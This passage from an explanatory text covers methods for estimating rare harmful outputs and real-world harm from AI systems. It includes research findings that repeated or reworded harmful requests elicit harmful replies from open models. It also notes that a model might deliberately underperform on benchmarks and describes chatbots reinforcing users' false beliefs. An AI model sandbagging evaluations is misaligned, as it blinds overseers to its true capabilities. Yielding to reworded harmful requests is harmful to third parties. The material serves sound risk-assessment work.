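In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used models small enough to run billions of times, so they could check estimates of rare-output probabilities against the true values. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs through each model to find single tokens that it produced with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. With so few runs, ordinary sampling would almost never have found the token.

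One of Wu and Hilton's importance sampling methods calculates which input tokens push the model towards the rare output and samples those more often, treating each position in the input separately. Another takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and the random walk did best on the larger models. But many raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates using a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Someone assessing a real chatbot couldn't fit such a formula because they wouldn't have the true probabilities.

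#### Recent methods for larger models

Importance sampling reduces the number of test runs most when failures cluster around particular inputs. Kim and colleagues gave three models school maths problems with varying names and numbers. On one problem, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, involved the fraction 2/7. The researchers concentrated on values that had already caused failures and reached the same precision as ordinary sampling with up to 156 times fewer runs. But this procedure needs at least one failure to start from, so it offers little for harms that nobody has managed to trigger. The researchers also left out pairs of models and problems that produced too few failures.

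In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make failures easier to trigger by adding a set of numbers to the model's internal calculations that makes it less likely to refuse. They sample replies from this unsafe version and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. The results generally matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer. The method requires access to the model's learned parameters, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

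Angell and colleagues also used these estimates to test a forecast based on extreme value theory. They used 30% of 7,725 harmful requests to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, and the forecast was accurate. However, the test was easy because the requests were 25 rewordings each of 309 originals, so a random split would put rewordings of almost every original in both parts.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare events in closed models in stages. To estimate how often a reply is extremely long, an assessor might first find the length that one reply in ten exceeds. The assessor then varies the prompts that produced those long replies, finds the length that one in ten of the new replies exceeds, and so on. Multiplying the one-in-ten fractions from six stages gives a probability of one in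 a million.

Eshra and colleagues estimated such probabilities for 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, from as few as 200 replies. The method suits behaviour that comes in degrees, such as length or repetition, but it is harder to identify intermediate stages for an agent that either deletes the accounts or doesn't. The prompts were also strings of tokens generated by a mathematical rule, not questions from users. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against treating their figures as rates in deployment.

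### Estimating without finding a failure

Importance sampling needs examples of the failure. Wu and Hilton also tested *activation extrapolation*, which can estimate a probability without any.

Suppose the chatbot gives a fatal answer only if it both misreads a drug's name and overlooks the pharmacist's list. In 65,000 test questions, it makes each mistake 65 times but never both on the same question. If the mistakes are independent, the probability of both is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. If they share a cause, such as misspelled names, the probability could be much higher. Without assuming independence, the test rules out only rates above about one in 22,000, by the rule of three.

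Wu and Hilton estimated the probability of a rare output using a model's activations, the numbers it calculates on the way to an output. They split the activations from each run into two uncorrelated parts and treated the parts as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part turns *n* runs into *n*² artificial ones, so 65,536 runs can give about 4.3 billion. The estimate is the share of these artificial runs that would produce the rare output.

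This method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton still want to develop it, because some failures may be practically impossible to find by searching. Their example is a model that calculates a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but treating the codes as random gives a good estimate of the chosen code's probability. Their experiments used models with at most four layers and outputs of a single token, a much simpler case than an agent that deletes accounts.

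### Adding evidence from before the test

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it. The bookkeeper's agent may use a model with a good record, and its developer may have convincing reasons to think the approval step catches mistakes.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* includes this knowledge in a prior and makes the choice of prior less arbitrary. The assessor states only one belief, such as 90% confidence that the agent destroys accounts in at most one run in 100,000. The calculation then uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with that belief.

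Suppose the assessor wants to claim that the failure rate is at most *b* and starts with confidence θ that it is at most a lower rate, ε. The most pessimistic prior puts probability θ exactly at ε. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above *b*, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as it can be for a false claim. After *n* clean runs, the odds that the claim is true are then at least

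θ / (1 − θ) × [(1 − ε) / (1 − *b*)]^*n*.

The table applies this to a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 runs, with ε at one in 100,000.

| Confidence in ε before testing | Confidence in the claim after 10,000 clean runs | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | about 8,300 |
| 50% | 71% | about 33,000 |
| 10% | 21% | about 57,000 |

The rule of three requires 30,000 clean runs for the same claim, so strong earlier evidence can replace more than two thirds of the testing. But the method is conservative only about the shape of the prior, and it does not correct for an assessor who starts out too confident. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence when the evidence justifies 50% will report 96% instead of 71%. The test may not expose the mistake, because an agent that fails once in 10,000 runs has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 runs without failing.

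For much rarer harms, almost all the confidence comes from what the assessor believed before the test. If the claimed rate of harm is one in a million, 10,000 clean runs multiply the odds that the claim is true by at most 1.01. Littlewood and Strigini took a similar view in 1993. They thought that combining several kinds of evidence would let engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but not as high as the most demanding systems need.

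The bookkeeper may care less about the rate than about whether her agent will run for the coming years without an accident. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability that a model completes its next *n* tasks without failure when the tasks arise as they do in practice. If an assessor started with 90% confidence and saw 10,000 clean runs, the most pessimistic prior for this question gives an 88% chance of another 10,000 clean runs.

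### When someone is searching for the rare case

The calculations so far treat harmful cases as accidents, but an attacker looks for them deliberately. Three million harmless replies to ordinary questions are no evidence of how the system would answer a question that only an attacker would ask.

Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99^n. This is about 10% for 10 attempts, about 63% for 100, and above 99% for 500.

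Whether attempts are independent depends on what the attacker varies. Suppose 1% of attack messages always work and the rest never do. Someone who sends one randomly chosen message 100 times has a 1% chance of success, while someone who sends 100 different messages has a 63% chance. An attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed more often.

Simply repeating a request can reveal harms that a single test misses. Angell and colleagues gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without tricks to get around their safety training. They first took one reply to each request, choosing the most likely token at every step, and then sampled 10,000 replies with some randomness.

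| Model | Requests with a harmful reply on one try | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B succeeded within 10,000 tries, whereas practically all would have if each had a 0.3% chance of success per try. The average success rate on one try is therefore a poor guide to the success rate over many. These are small models, and larger commercial systems with additional filters may resist repeated tries better or worse.

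Rewording a request can raise the chance of a harmful reply more than repeating it does. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 versions of each request, keeping the meaning the same and not trying to create an attack. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the most effective version raised the estimated probability of a harmful reply from about one in 8 million to 28%. An attacker who sent the original 100 times would have had about a one in 77,000 chance of getting at least one harmful reply, compared with 96% for sending the reworded version ten times.

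An assessor should report how attackers' chance of success changes with the number of attempts, separately from the rate of harm in ordinary use, and state whether the testers could change their messages after a refusal. Safeguards also affect this chance. If the provider blocks an account after ten failed attempts, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 10% chance of success with one account, but about 63% with ten.

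## Linking behaviour to damage

A harmful answer does damage only if somebody acts on it and the action leaves them or someone else worse off than they would otherwise have been. An agent can act without a human, for example by deleting files, but the action still does damage only if it leaves someone worse off. The rate of harmful behaviour that an assessor estimates from tests is therefore only one factor in the probability of harm.

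### From harmful answers to injuries

Suppose, with invented figures, that people hold a billion conversations with a chatbot in a year and one in a million contains a harmful answer. People act on 5% of these answers, and 10% of those actions cause an injury. The expected number of injuries is

1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 5.

If a chatbot gives 1,000 harmful answers, people act on 50 of them, and five people are harmed, then the harm rate is 1/200 of the rate of harmful answers.

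Each factor must apply to the cases left by the previous one. The 10% must be the injury rate among people who act on harmful answers, which can differ a lot from the rate if everyone who received one acted on it. Suppose half the harmful answers go to frail people, who act on 9% of them and are injured in 19% of those cases. The other half go to robust people, for whom both rates are 1%. The averages across the two groups are still 5% and 10%, but there are now about 8.6 injuries per 1,000 harmful answers instead of 5, because the people most likely to act are also the most easily injured.

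The provider can count conversations fairly exactly, but it may know each of the other three factors only to within a factor of 3. The rate of harmful answers, for example, might be anywhere from one in three million to three in a million. Errors in factors multiply, so they are easiest to combine as logarithms, where a factor of 3 becomes an error of ±ln 3, or about ±1.10. If the three errors are independent and follow bell curves on this scale, the combined error is √3 × 1.10, or about 1.90, which corresponds to a factor of 6.7. The expected number of injuries then ranges from 5 / 6.7 to 5 × 6.7, or roughly 0.7 to 34.

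If all three errors went the same way, the estimate of five injuries could be wrong by a factor of 27, giving a range of 0.2 to 135. This range extends much further above five than below it, which raises the average. If each factor of 3 marks a 95% interval, the average is about eight injuries, so an assessor who reports only the middle estimate of five understates the expected harm.

Even if the provider ran enough tests before release to learn the exact rate of harmful answers, the range would narrow only to about 1.1 to 24. The remaining uncertainty is about what people do with the answers and what happens to those people afterwards, which no test of the chatbot alone can measure.

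### Worse off than otherwise

The last factor in the chain compares what happened with what would have happened without the chatbot. Suppose the man on warfarin follows the chatbot's advice, takes ibuprofen and bleeds. He is no worse off for using the chatbot if he would have taken ibuprofen anyway, but much worse off if he would otherwise have rung a pharmacist who would have warned him.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give this comparison a mathematical form. They start from what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, under which an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. They replace "without it" with a *default action* that the assessor chooses, such as giving no answer or following a clinical guideline. The harm of an action with outcome *y* is then

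Σ *P*(*y*\*) × max(0, *U*(*y*\*) − *U*(*y*)),

where *y*\* is an outcome that the default action might have produced, *P*(*y*\*) is its probability given everything that did happen, and *U* measures how good an outcome is for the person. The maximum ensures that only losses count. If a bleed has a value of 0 and no bleed a value of 1, and there is a 30% chance that the man would have taken ibuprofen and bled anyway, the harm is 0.7. Adding up such figures gives the expected number of people who bled because of the chatbot.

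Whether a system counts as having harmed someone can depend on the default chosen for comparison. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a patient who dies because a hospital's AI system overlooked an operable tumour. The family argues that a human would probably have found it. The hospital replies that the system makes fewer mistakes than humans overall, so the fair comparison is with the other outcomes possible under the policy of using it. The two sides can agree on every medical fact and still disagree about whether the system harmed the patient. An assessor should therefore state the default in the specification, along with the people and the kinds of damage covered.

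Richens and colleagues show why counting outcomes isn't enough to measure harm, using two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients recover. But treatment 1 kills no one, while half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have survived untreated, so treatment 2 harms 10% of patients. The recovery rates match because treatment 2 also saves more patients who would have died untreated (40% of all patients, against 30% for treatment 1).

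In their model of aripiprazole, a drug for schizophrenia, the difference affects the choice of dose. A dose slightly below the one with the greatest average benefit cuts the expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%. The 90% figure depends on assumptions about how each patient would have fared without the drug, which trial data can't confirm.

#### A crash that prevented a worse one

Beckers and colleagues object that comparing outcomes with and without an action fails when a second cause would have taken effect without the first. In their main example, a driverless car will hit a stationary car within eight seconds if it stays on course. Its passenger, Bob, would have ten seconds to take over if alerted. The car instead steers into the safety fence, injuring Bob less badly than the collision would have. They ask whether the car has harmed him.

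Suppose we assign a value of 1 to Bob being uninjured, 0.5 to the fence injury and 0 to the worse injury. The car left Bob better off than if it had done nothing, so by the plain comparison it did not harm him.

Beckers and colleagues use a definition of *actual causation* that lets the assessor change the action while holding some other facts fixed. Bob was injured when his car steered into a fence and so did not hit a stationary car. If the assessor holds fixed that he did not hit the stationary car, Bob would have been uninjured had the car not steered into the fence, so steering into the fence caused his injury. Under their definition, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse than some alternative and below a *default utility*, the level of wellbeing the person could expect. If the default is being uninjured, the car harmed Bob.

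A stricter category accounts for the manufacturer's defence. An action *strictly* harms someone only if the alternative would not have turned out worse. Doing nothing would have been worse, so by that comparison the car did not strictly harm Bob. But Bob says he would have swerved around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If he is right and an alert counts as an option, the car strictly harmed him.

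| Method | Comparison | Value for Bob in the comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| With and without | The car does nothing | 0 | No harm |
| Actual causation | No steering into the fence, and still no collision | 1 | Harm, but not strict harm |
| Actual causation, with an alert as an option | Bob takes over and swerves | 1 | Strict harm |

Richens and colleagues can reach either of the first two verdicts, because their general definition lets the assessor count only some of the routes by which an action affects a person. The harm is 0.5 if the assessor counts only the direct route through the fence, and zero if the assessor also counts preventing the collision. Beckers and colleagues complain that this lets people tailor the result, and they want a principled rule for choosing the routes.

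Richens and colleagues reply with a case where actual causation seems to count too much as harm. A soldier is drowning, and his officer decides not to swim out to save him. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and another shoots him because the officer doesn't. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter doesn't fire, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the officer's decision counts as a cause of his death and as a harm. This does look like the wrong verdict, since the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

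When estimating a probability, the assessor can mostly avoid this dispute by deciding what the figure is for. Suppose the medicines chatbot's answers contributed to 20 bleeds, but six of those patients would have got the same bad advice from a friend. A court or an incident investigator will want to know about all 20. A hospital deciding whether to switch the chatbot on should care about the 14 it could prevent by leaving it off, minus any bleeds that the chatbot's correct warnings would prevent. The plain comparison of outcomes with and without the chatbot suits the hospital's question better, and it is the one a randomised trial can measure.

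### Harm that an average can hide

A trial doesn't show what would have happened to any particular participant under the other condition. If a trial finds that a chatbot makes no difference on average, the chatbot may have affected nobody, or it may have harmed some people and helped others by the same amount overall. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives the example of a website where the click rate is 50% in both the old and the new version. The change might affect nobody, or it might turn every clicker into a non-clicker and every non-clicker into a clicker.

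The data do set limits. Let *q*₀ be the share of people who do badly without the system and *q*₁ the share who do badly with it. The share harmed is at least

max(0, *q*₁ − *q*₀)

because any overall increase in bad outcomes must come from people whom the system made worse off. It is at most

min(*q*₁, 1 − *q*₀)

because everyone harmed must do badly with the system and would have done well without it. For the website, these limits are 0 and 50%. For both of the treatments that Richens and colleagues describe, they are 0 and 20%, so even an enormous trial could not reveal that one harms nobody and the other harms 10%. Kallus proves that no method can narrow such limits without further information or assumptions.

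Information about the participants sometimes narrows the range of possible values for the share harmed. Suppose 10% of people become much lonelier over a year with a chatbot, and 10% do without one. The average effect is zero, but the share harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 10%. Now suppose half the participants live alone, and 16% of them become much lonelier with the chatbot, compared with 10% without it. Among the others, 4% do with the chatbot and 10% without it. The chatbot must then have harmed at least 6% of those living alone, which is 3% of all participants.

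The chatbot must have harmed at least 6% of those who live alone, and so at least 3% of all participants. The upper limit stays at 10% because, when bad outcomes are rare, it equals the rate of bad outcomes among users, and splitting users into groups doesn't lower it.

Kallus applied the method to a French experiment with job counselling. Moving unemployed people from private counsellors to public ones slightly raised the average rate of finding work within six months. The lower limit on the share harmed was zero when calculated without information about the participants, but above zero when that information was included, even after allowing for sampling error. So some people who would have found work with a private counsellor did not find it with a public one, which the average alone would not have shown. The method can't identify these people, and the result covers only the kind of people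 who took part.

### What randomised trials of AI systems measure

Trials can replace several links of the chain at once because they measure what happens to people. The assessor does not need to know how often a chatbot misbehaves or how often users follow its advice. Random assignment matters because lonely people may turn to chatbots for company, so finding that heavy users are lonelier than light users would not by itself show that the chatbot made them lonely.

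*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week randomised trial by researchers from MIT and OpenAI, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with chatbots, or about 11 a day each. The researchers measured four outcomes, including loneliness, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. These outcomes measure psychological harm directly. A count of bad replies would miss that harm, because a person can become dependent on a chatbot whose every reply is harmless.

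A score does not by itself give a probability of harm. An average rise of 0.1 points in problematic use might mean that everyone got slightly worse or that one person in 20 rose by two points. To estimate the probability, the assessor would have to choose a level that counts as harm, preferably before seeing the data, and compare how many people reach it in each group. Averages are least informative when effects vary between people, and the researchers expected them to vary considerably with personality and with how much people socialise.

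The trial was also too small and short to detect rare harms. By the rule of three, if none of 981 people suffers a particular injury in four weeks, that injury could still affect up to about 0.3% of people over the same period, or 3,000 in a million. Randomly assigning people to different versions of a chatbot can show which version is worse, but measuring the effect of using a chatbot at all requires a control group without one.

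When users intend harm, the damage falls on third parties, and no ethical trial can allow that. Researchers can instead measure how much an AI system improves people's skills. Hong and colleagues did this in a laboratory trial published in 2026, with 153 novices and AI models from mid-2025. A trial of this size can detect only large differences, because with two equal groups and success rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 16 percentage points.

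Such a trial estimates one link, the probability that someone who tries a task succeeds with or without help. It doesn't measure how many people would try, whether they could complete the remaining steps, or how many others they would injure. The models tested are also more than a year old. To estimate the probability of harm from such a result, an assessor has to estimate the other links separately.

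### Scenario models for harm to third parties

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step method for linking behaviour to damage, developed for cyberattacks.

1. Choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. Their examples produce 560 combinations, which they reduce to a few by removing implausible ones and favouring those with historical precedents or where AI is likely to help most.
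2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that each step succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI, from past attacks and incident reports.
4. Choose measurable indicators of what an AI model can do, mainly *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of test tasks.
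5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model with a given benchmark result.
6. Combine the answers by simulation into a distribution of annual damage.

The table below shows steps 2, 3 and 5 for an invented scenario in which criminals lock small firms' files and demand a ransom.

| Quantity | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 |
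| Probability of getting into the firm's network | 20% | 30% |
| Probability of locking the files once inside | 20% | 20% |
| Damage per successful attack | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Successful attacks per year | 80 | 180 |
| Annual damage | $4 million | $9 million |

AI raises two of the quantities by half, and the damage more than doubles because the quantities are multiplied together. If attackers have several independent ways to get in, the risk model uses the probability that at least one works.

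The $5 million difference is the effect of AI in general. Releasing one more model may have a much smaller effect if criminals could use a similar one instead, so the choice of default matters as much here as it did for the man on warfarin.

#### How the experts' answers become a distribution

Murray and colleagues ask experts how likely it is that a criminal group with access to a model could write a particular type of malicious software, if a certain task is the hardest the model can reliably solve. They repeat the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. They can then use the answers to estimate this likelihood for a new model from its benchmark results, without calling the experts together again.

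For each quantity, each expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the extremes. The experts first answer alone, then discuss and revise their answers. A single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the type of attack involved, and few people do.

A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from the range that expert considers plausible, and calculates the damage. It repeats this thousands of times. The share of results above, say, $20 million is the estimated probability that annual damage exceeds that amount. The calculation is the same as for the five injuries, except that simulation can handle ranges of any shape. Drawing all the values from one expert at a time also preserves some of the dependence between the quantities, since an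 expert who thinks attackers are skilled will probably give high figures for several steps.

Murray and colleagues' cyber work produced at least one prediction that others could check. One model predicts that once AI systems score nearly perfectly on BountyBench, a hacking benchmark, mid-level groups will each carry out substantially more "double extortion" attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and also threaten to publish them. These groups are in the middle of a five-level scale that runs from hobbyists to the most capable states. The researchers expect the increase to be large enough for firms that track cyberattacks to notice.

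### How far to trust elicited numbers

The calculation is simple, so the accuracy of the result depends on the experts' answers. To test whether a reviewer would accept any figures he was given, Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This suggests that he checked the figures carefully, but the test involved only one person and can't show that the other nine figures were right.

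To save experts' time, Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. When they gave it two benchmarks that measure similar abilities, its estimates of how much AI would help attackers differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. But on another test, its answers closely matched those of only one of two groups of human experts. The researchers acknowledge that two methods can agree without either being correct.

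Some of the method's simplifications make the risk look smaller than it is. The model leaves out any route to success that nobody listed. Its ranges reflect uncertainty about average damage, so they miss rare attacks that do far more damage than usual, which Murray and colleagues recommend modelling separately. The model also assumes that the number of attackers is unrelated to their chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more criminals. If the number of groups in the invented scenario rose from 100 to 150, the damage with AI would rise from $9 million to $13.5 million.

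Errors that affect every scenario at once are more serious. If a model scores lower on benchmarks than it could, because the testers didn't try hard enough to elicit its abilities or because it deliberately underperformed, every estimate based on those scores will be too low. Averaging over more experts wouldn't help, since they would all rely on the same scores.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, raises a broader objection to borrowing methods from hardware engineering, such as the *fault tree*, which traces a failure back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Valves and circuits fail largely at random, and engineers have measured how often. Software fails because of its design, so it fails every time the same conditions recur. Khlaaf argues that methods built for random failures are poorly suited to finding design faults.

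Her objection applies most directly to estimates of how often an AI system itself goes wrong. Murray and colleagues use a similar tree for the steps of a human attack, where there are at least past attacks to learn from. But attackers don't behave like valves either, because they can change their approach or choose a weaker target after failing to get into one network. An expert's estimate of a 20% probability of success may therefore become inaccurate before the end of the year it was meant to cover.

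Khlaaf also argues that nobody can assess the risk of a general-purpose model without first stating the conditions in which it will operate, because it has too many possible uses. Scenario models specify those conditions in detail, but they cover only the scenarios someone chose. Murray and colleagues say they had to sacrifice breadth for depth and can't offer a figure for total risk. They also favoured attacks with historical precedents. They think this is reasonable for a forecast of the next 12 months, but it may miss attacks that only AI makes possible.

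These are good reasons to distrust a single figure from such a model, but most of them apply equally to an expert who says the risk is "significant". The expert also had to guess how many attackers there are and how often they succeed, but nobody can see those guesses. With the table, a critic who thinks AI raises the chance of getting in to 25% instead of 30% can recalculate the damage as $7.5 million. Murray and colleagues also point out that a prediction of tenfold damage can turn out wrong, which is hardly possible for a prediction of "significant" damage.

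The predictions will be difficult to check because AI models, defences and attackers all change at the same time. Murray and colleagues plan to register forecasts before trials that measure how much AI helps people carry out cyber tasks. Those trials would test the estimates for individual steps, but only records of real attacks can test the estimates of how many attackers there are and how much damage they do.

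## Counting harm once a system is in use

Records made after release can show whether estimates like these match what happened to people. But calculating a harm rate requires both a count of harms and a measure of exposure, and one organisation rarely has both. The provider of the medicines chatbot knows how many people asked about warfarin but seldom learns which of them bled. Hospitals treat patients who bleed without knowing what they had asked a chatbot.

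| Record | What it counts | What an assessor can divide by | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's logs | Signs of distress, bad answers or regret in conversations | Messages, conversations or users | Whatever people do after they close the chat |
| Incident databases | Events that somebody wrote up, usually a journalist | Nothing, unless usage figures come from elsewhere | Private, ordinary and unnoticed harm |
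| Health records | Injuries and illnesses that a clinician diagnosed | Patients, but seldom patients who used the system | Whether an AI system played a part |
| Insurance claims | Losses for which somebody claimed | Insured people, firms or miles | Small losses and uninsured ones |
| Court cases | Allegations and, years later, findings | Nothing | Harms over which nobody sues |
| Mandatory reports | Events above a legal threshold | Nothing, unless the authority also collects usage figures | Milder harms, and harms the provider never hears about |

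### Distress in ChatGPT conversations

Providers have the best exposure figures, and two of them have published rates. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many people show signs of a mental health crisis while using ChatGPT.

| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
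| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first two user shares come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. The categories overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. The weekly figures also don't give a yearly total. If 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning, they could be the same people all year or as many as 62 million different people.

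These figures measure distress among users, not harm that ChatGPT caused. Someone may open the chatbot because they are already thinking about suicide, and the conversation may help them, harm them or have no effect. If 0.15% of a chatbot's users would have had such thoughts that week anyway and typed them in, the logs would show 0.15% even if the chatbot never hurt anyone. The logs could show the same figure if the chatbot pushed some calm users into a crisis and talked others out of one. To estimate harm, an assessor would have to know what happened to these people afterwards and what would have happened to them without the chatbot.

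The figures also depend heavily on how OpenAI counts. It accepts some false positives to catch enough of the real cases. It warns that small differences in method can change such low rates considerably, and that later measurements may not be comparable. A rise from 0.15% to 0.20% the following year might therefore come from a new definition or new users, without any change in how the chatbot affects people.

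OpenAI's data on ChatGPT's replies come closer to measuring harm. OpenAI estimates that, in recent use, an update to GPT-5 reduced replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65% both in difficult mental health conversations and in those about self-harm and suicide, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. OpenAI didn't give the underlying rates, so nobody outside the company can calculate how many people still get a poor reply. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. The number of poor replies would also depend on who was judging, because the clinicians who judged them agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

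On purposely difficult test conversations, the share of replies that broke the guidelines fell from 73% to 8% for mental health (a reduction of 89%) and from 50% to 3% for emotional reliance (94%), but only from 23% to 9% for self-harm and suicide (61%). An assessor who had only these results would have overestimated the improvement in real use on two of the three subjects.

### False beliefs and regret in Claude conversations

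In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 to try to find cases where harm had already happened. They looked for "disempowerment", which they define as having false beliefs about reality, making value judgements that aren't one's own, or acting against one's values.

They distinguish the potential for disempowerment from *actualised* disempowerment. If Claude agrees with a man that the government is plotting against him, the conversation has the potential for disempowerment. If he then confronts the supposed plotters, the disempowerment is actualised. It is also actualised if a woman sends her former partner a message that Claude drafted, then comes back and says that it wasn't her and she should have trusted her intuition.

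A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels.

| What the model found | Share of conversations | Approximate number in 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1,140 |
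| Actualised distortion of beliefs | 0.048% (95% interval 0.045% to 0.052%) | 720 |
| Actualised distortion of actions | 0.018% (95% interval 0.016% to 0.021%) | 270 |

The 720 conversations are not a subset of the 1,140, because the model also looked for actualised cases where the potential was only moderate.

Sharma and colleagues think the actualised rates are probably too low, because the model could detect damage only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation. Most users who had acted on a false belief still held it, so they had no reason to complain. This is a good argument, but conversations the model flagged by mistake would raise the rates. The rates are per conversation, so they don't show how many people were affected.

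#### What the conversations reveal about cause

When a user sends a message that Claude wrote and regrets it within the hour, Claude clearly contributed to the outcome. Under a counterfactual definition, whether Claude caused harm depends on what the user would have sent otherwise. The transcript doesn't show that, and the user might have sent something worse.

The study also found that moderate or severe potential was more common among vulnerable users and among those who treated Claude as an authority. That could mean that vulnerability makes people easier to mislead, or that people who are already confused are more likely to ask Claude to confirm their beliefs.

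A separate analysis covered conversations on which users had left feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, especially after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to the new models, because the people who leave feedback, or their trust in AI, may have changed.

A change in topics could have a similar effect, just as more misspelled drug names would raise the medicines chatbot's error rate. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software. A shift towards relationships would therefore raise the overall rate even if Claude answered every question as before. Comparing rates within each topic would reveal this.

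Users also gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average. A provider that relied on complaints would therefore miss many of these cases and might count them as successes.

### Health records, claims and lawsuits

A hospital can investigate whether a chatbot contributes to bleeding even if the hospital can't see the chatbot's logs. It can run a *case-control study*, asking patients about their chatbot use and comparing those who bled with similar patients who didn't. Suppose 60 of 200 warfarin patients with a serious bleed had asked a chatbot about medicines in the week before, compared with 40 of 200 warfarin patients without a serious bleed. The odds of having asked are 60 to 140 in the first group and 40 to 160 in the second, so they are about 1.7 times as high among those who bled.

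Because serious bleeding is rare, this ratio approximates how many times as likely chatbot users are to bleed as non-users. It doesn't prove that the chatbot caused the bleeding, since people who feel unwell or have just started a new drug may both ask more questions and bleed more. Patients who have had a bleed may also try harder to remember whether they used a chatbot. The hospital can reduce the first problem by matching patients on their illnesses and prescriptions, and the second by asking to see the conversations.

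Insurers know how many people or firms they cover, so they can calculate how often claims occur. This has made claims data useful for measuring harm from driverless cars. But the data include only the kinds of losses that a policy covers. A policy on a bookkeeper's computer systems, for example, might pay for reconstructing the accounts but not compensate a client for a week of worry.

Lawsuits cover far fewer people in much more detail. In the case the Australian Psychological Society mentions, a family alleges that ChatGPT guided a teenager to take his own life. A court can order a company to hand over conversations and can hear experts on what caused a death, which no other record in the table allows. But an allegation isn't a finding, and the number of lawsuits depends on who can afford a lawyer and on what earlier claimants won, so dividing it by the number of users would give a rate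 of litigation rather than a rate of harm.

### Databases built from news stories

Incident databases record harms from many AI systems. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) compares nine of them and gives the number of entries in each as of July 2026. The AI incidents monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has over 16,600 entries. The AI Incident Database, a volunteer effort started by one of the paper's writers, has over 1,500, and a collection by academics has 32. The sizes differ so much partly because the databases cover different things. Some include unethical uses of AI, while others accept only weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

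Counts of incident database entries alone don't give a harm rate, because they don't account for how much people use the systems. If entries about chatbots doubled in a year while the number of conversations tripled, entries per conversation would fall by a third, even though the database would seem to show a growing problem. Most of the databases also rely on media articles rather than reports from the organisations involved. Journalists cover what is new, so later cases of a familiar harm, such as bleeding after bad chatbot advice, may never get an entry.

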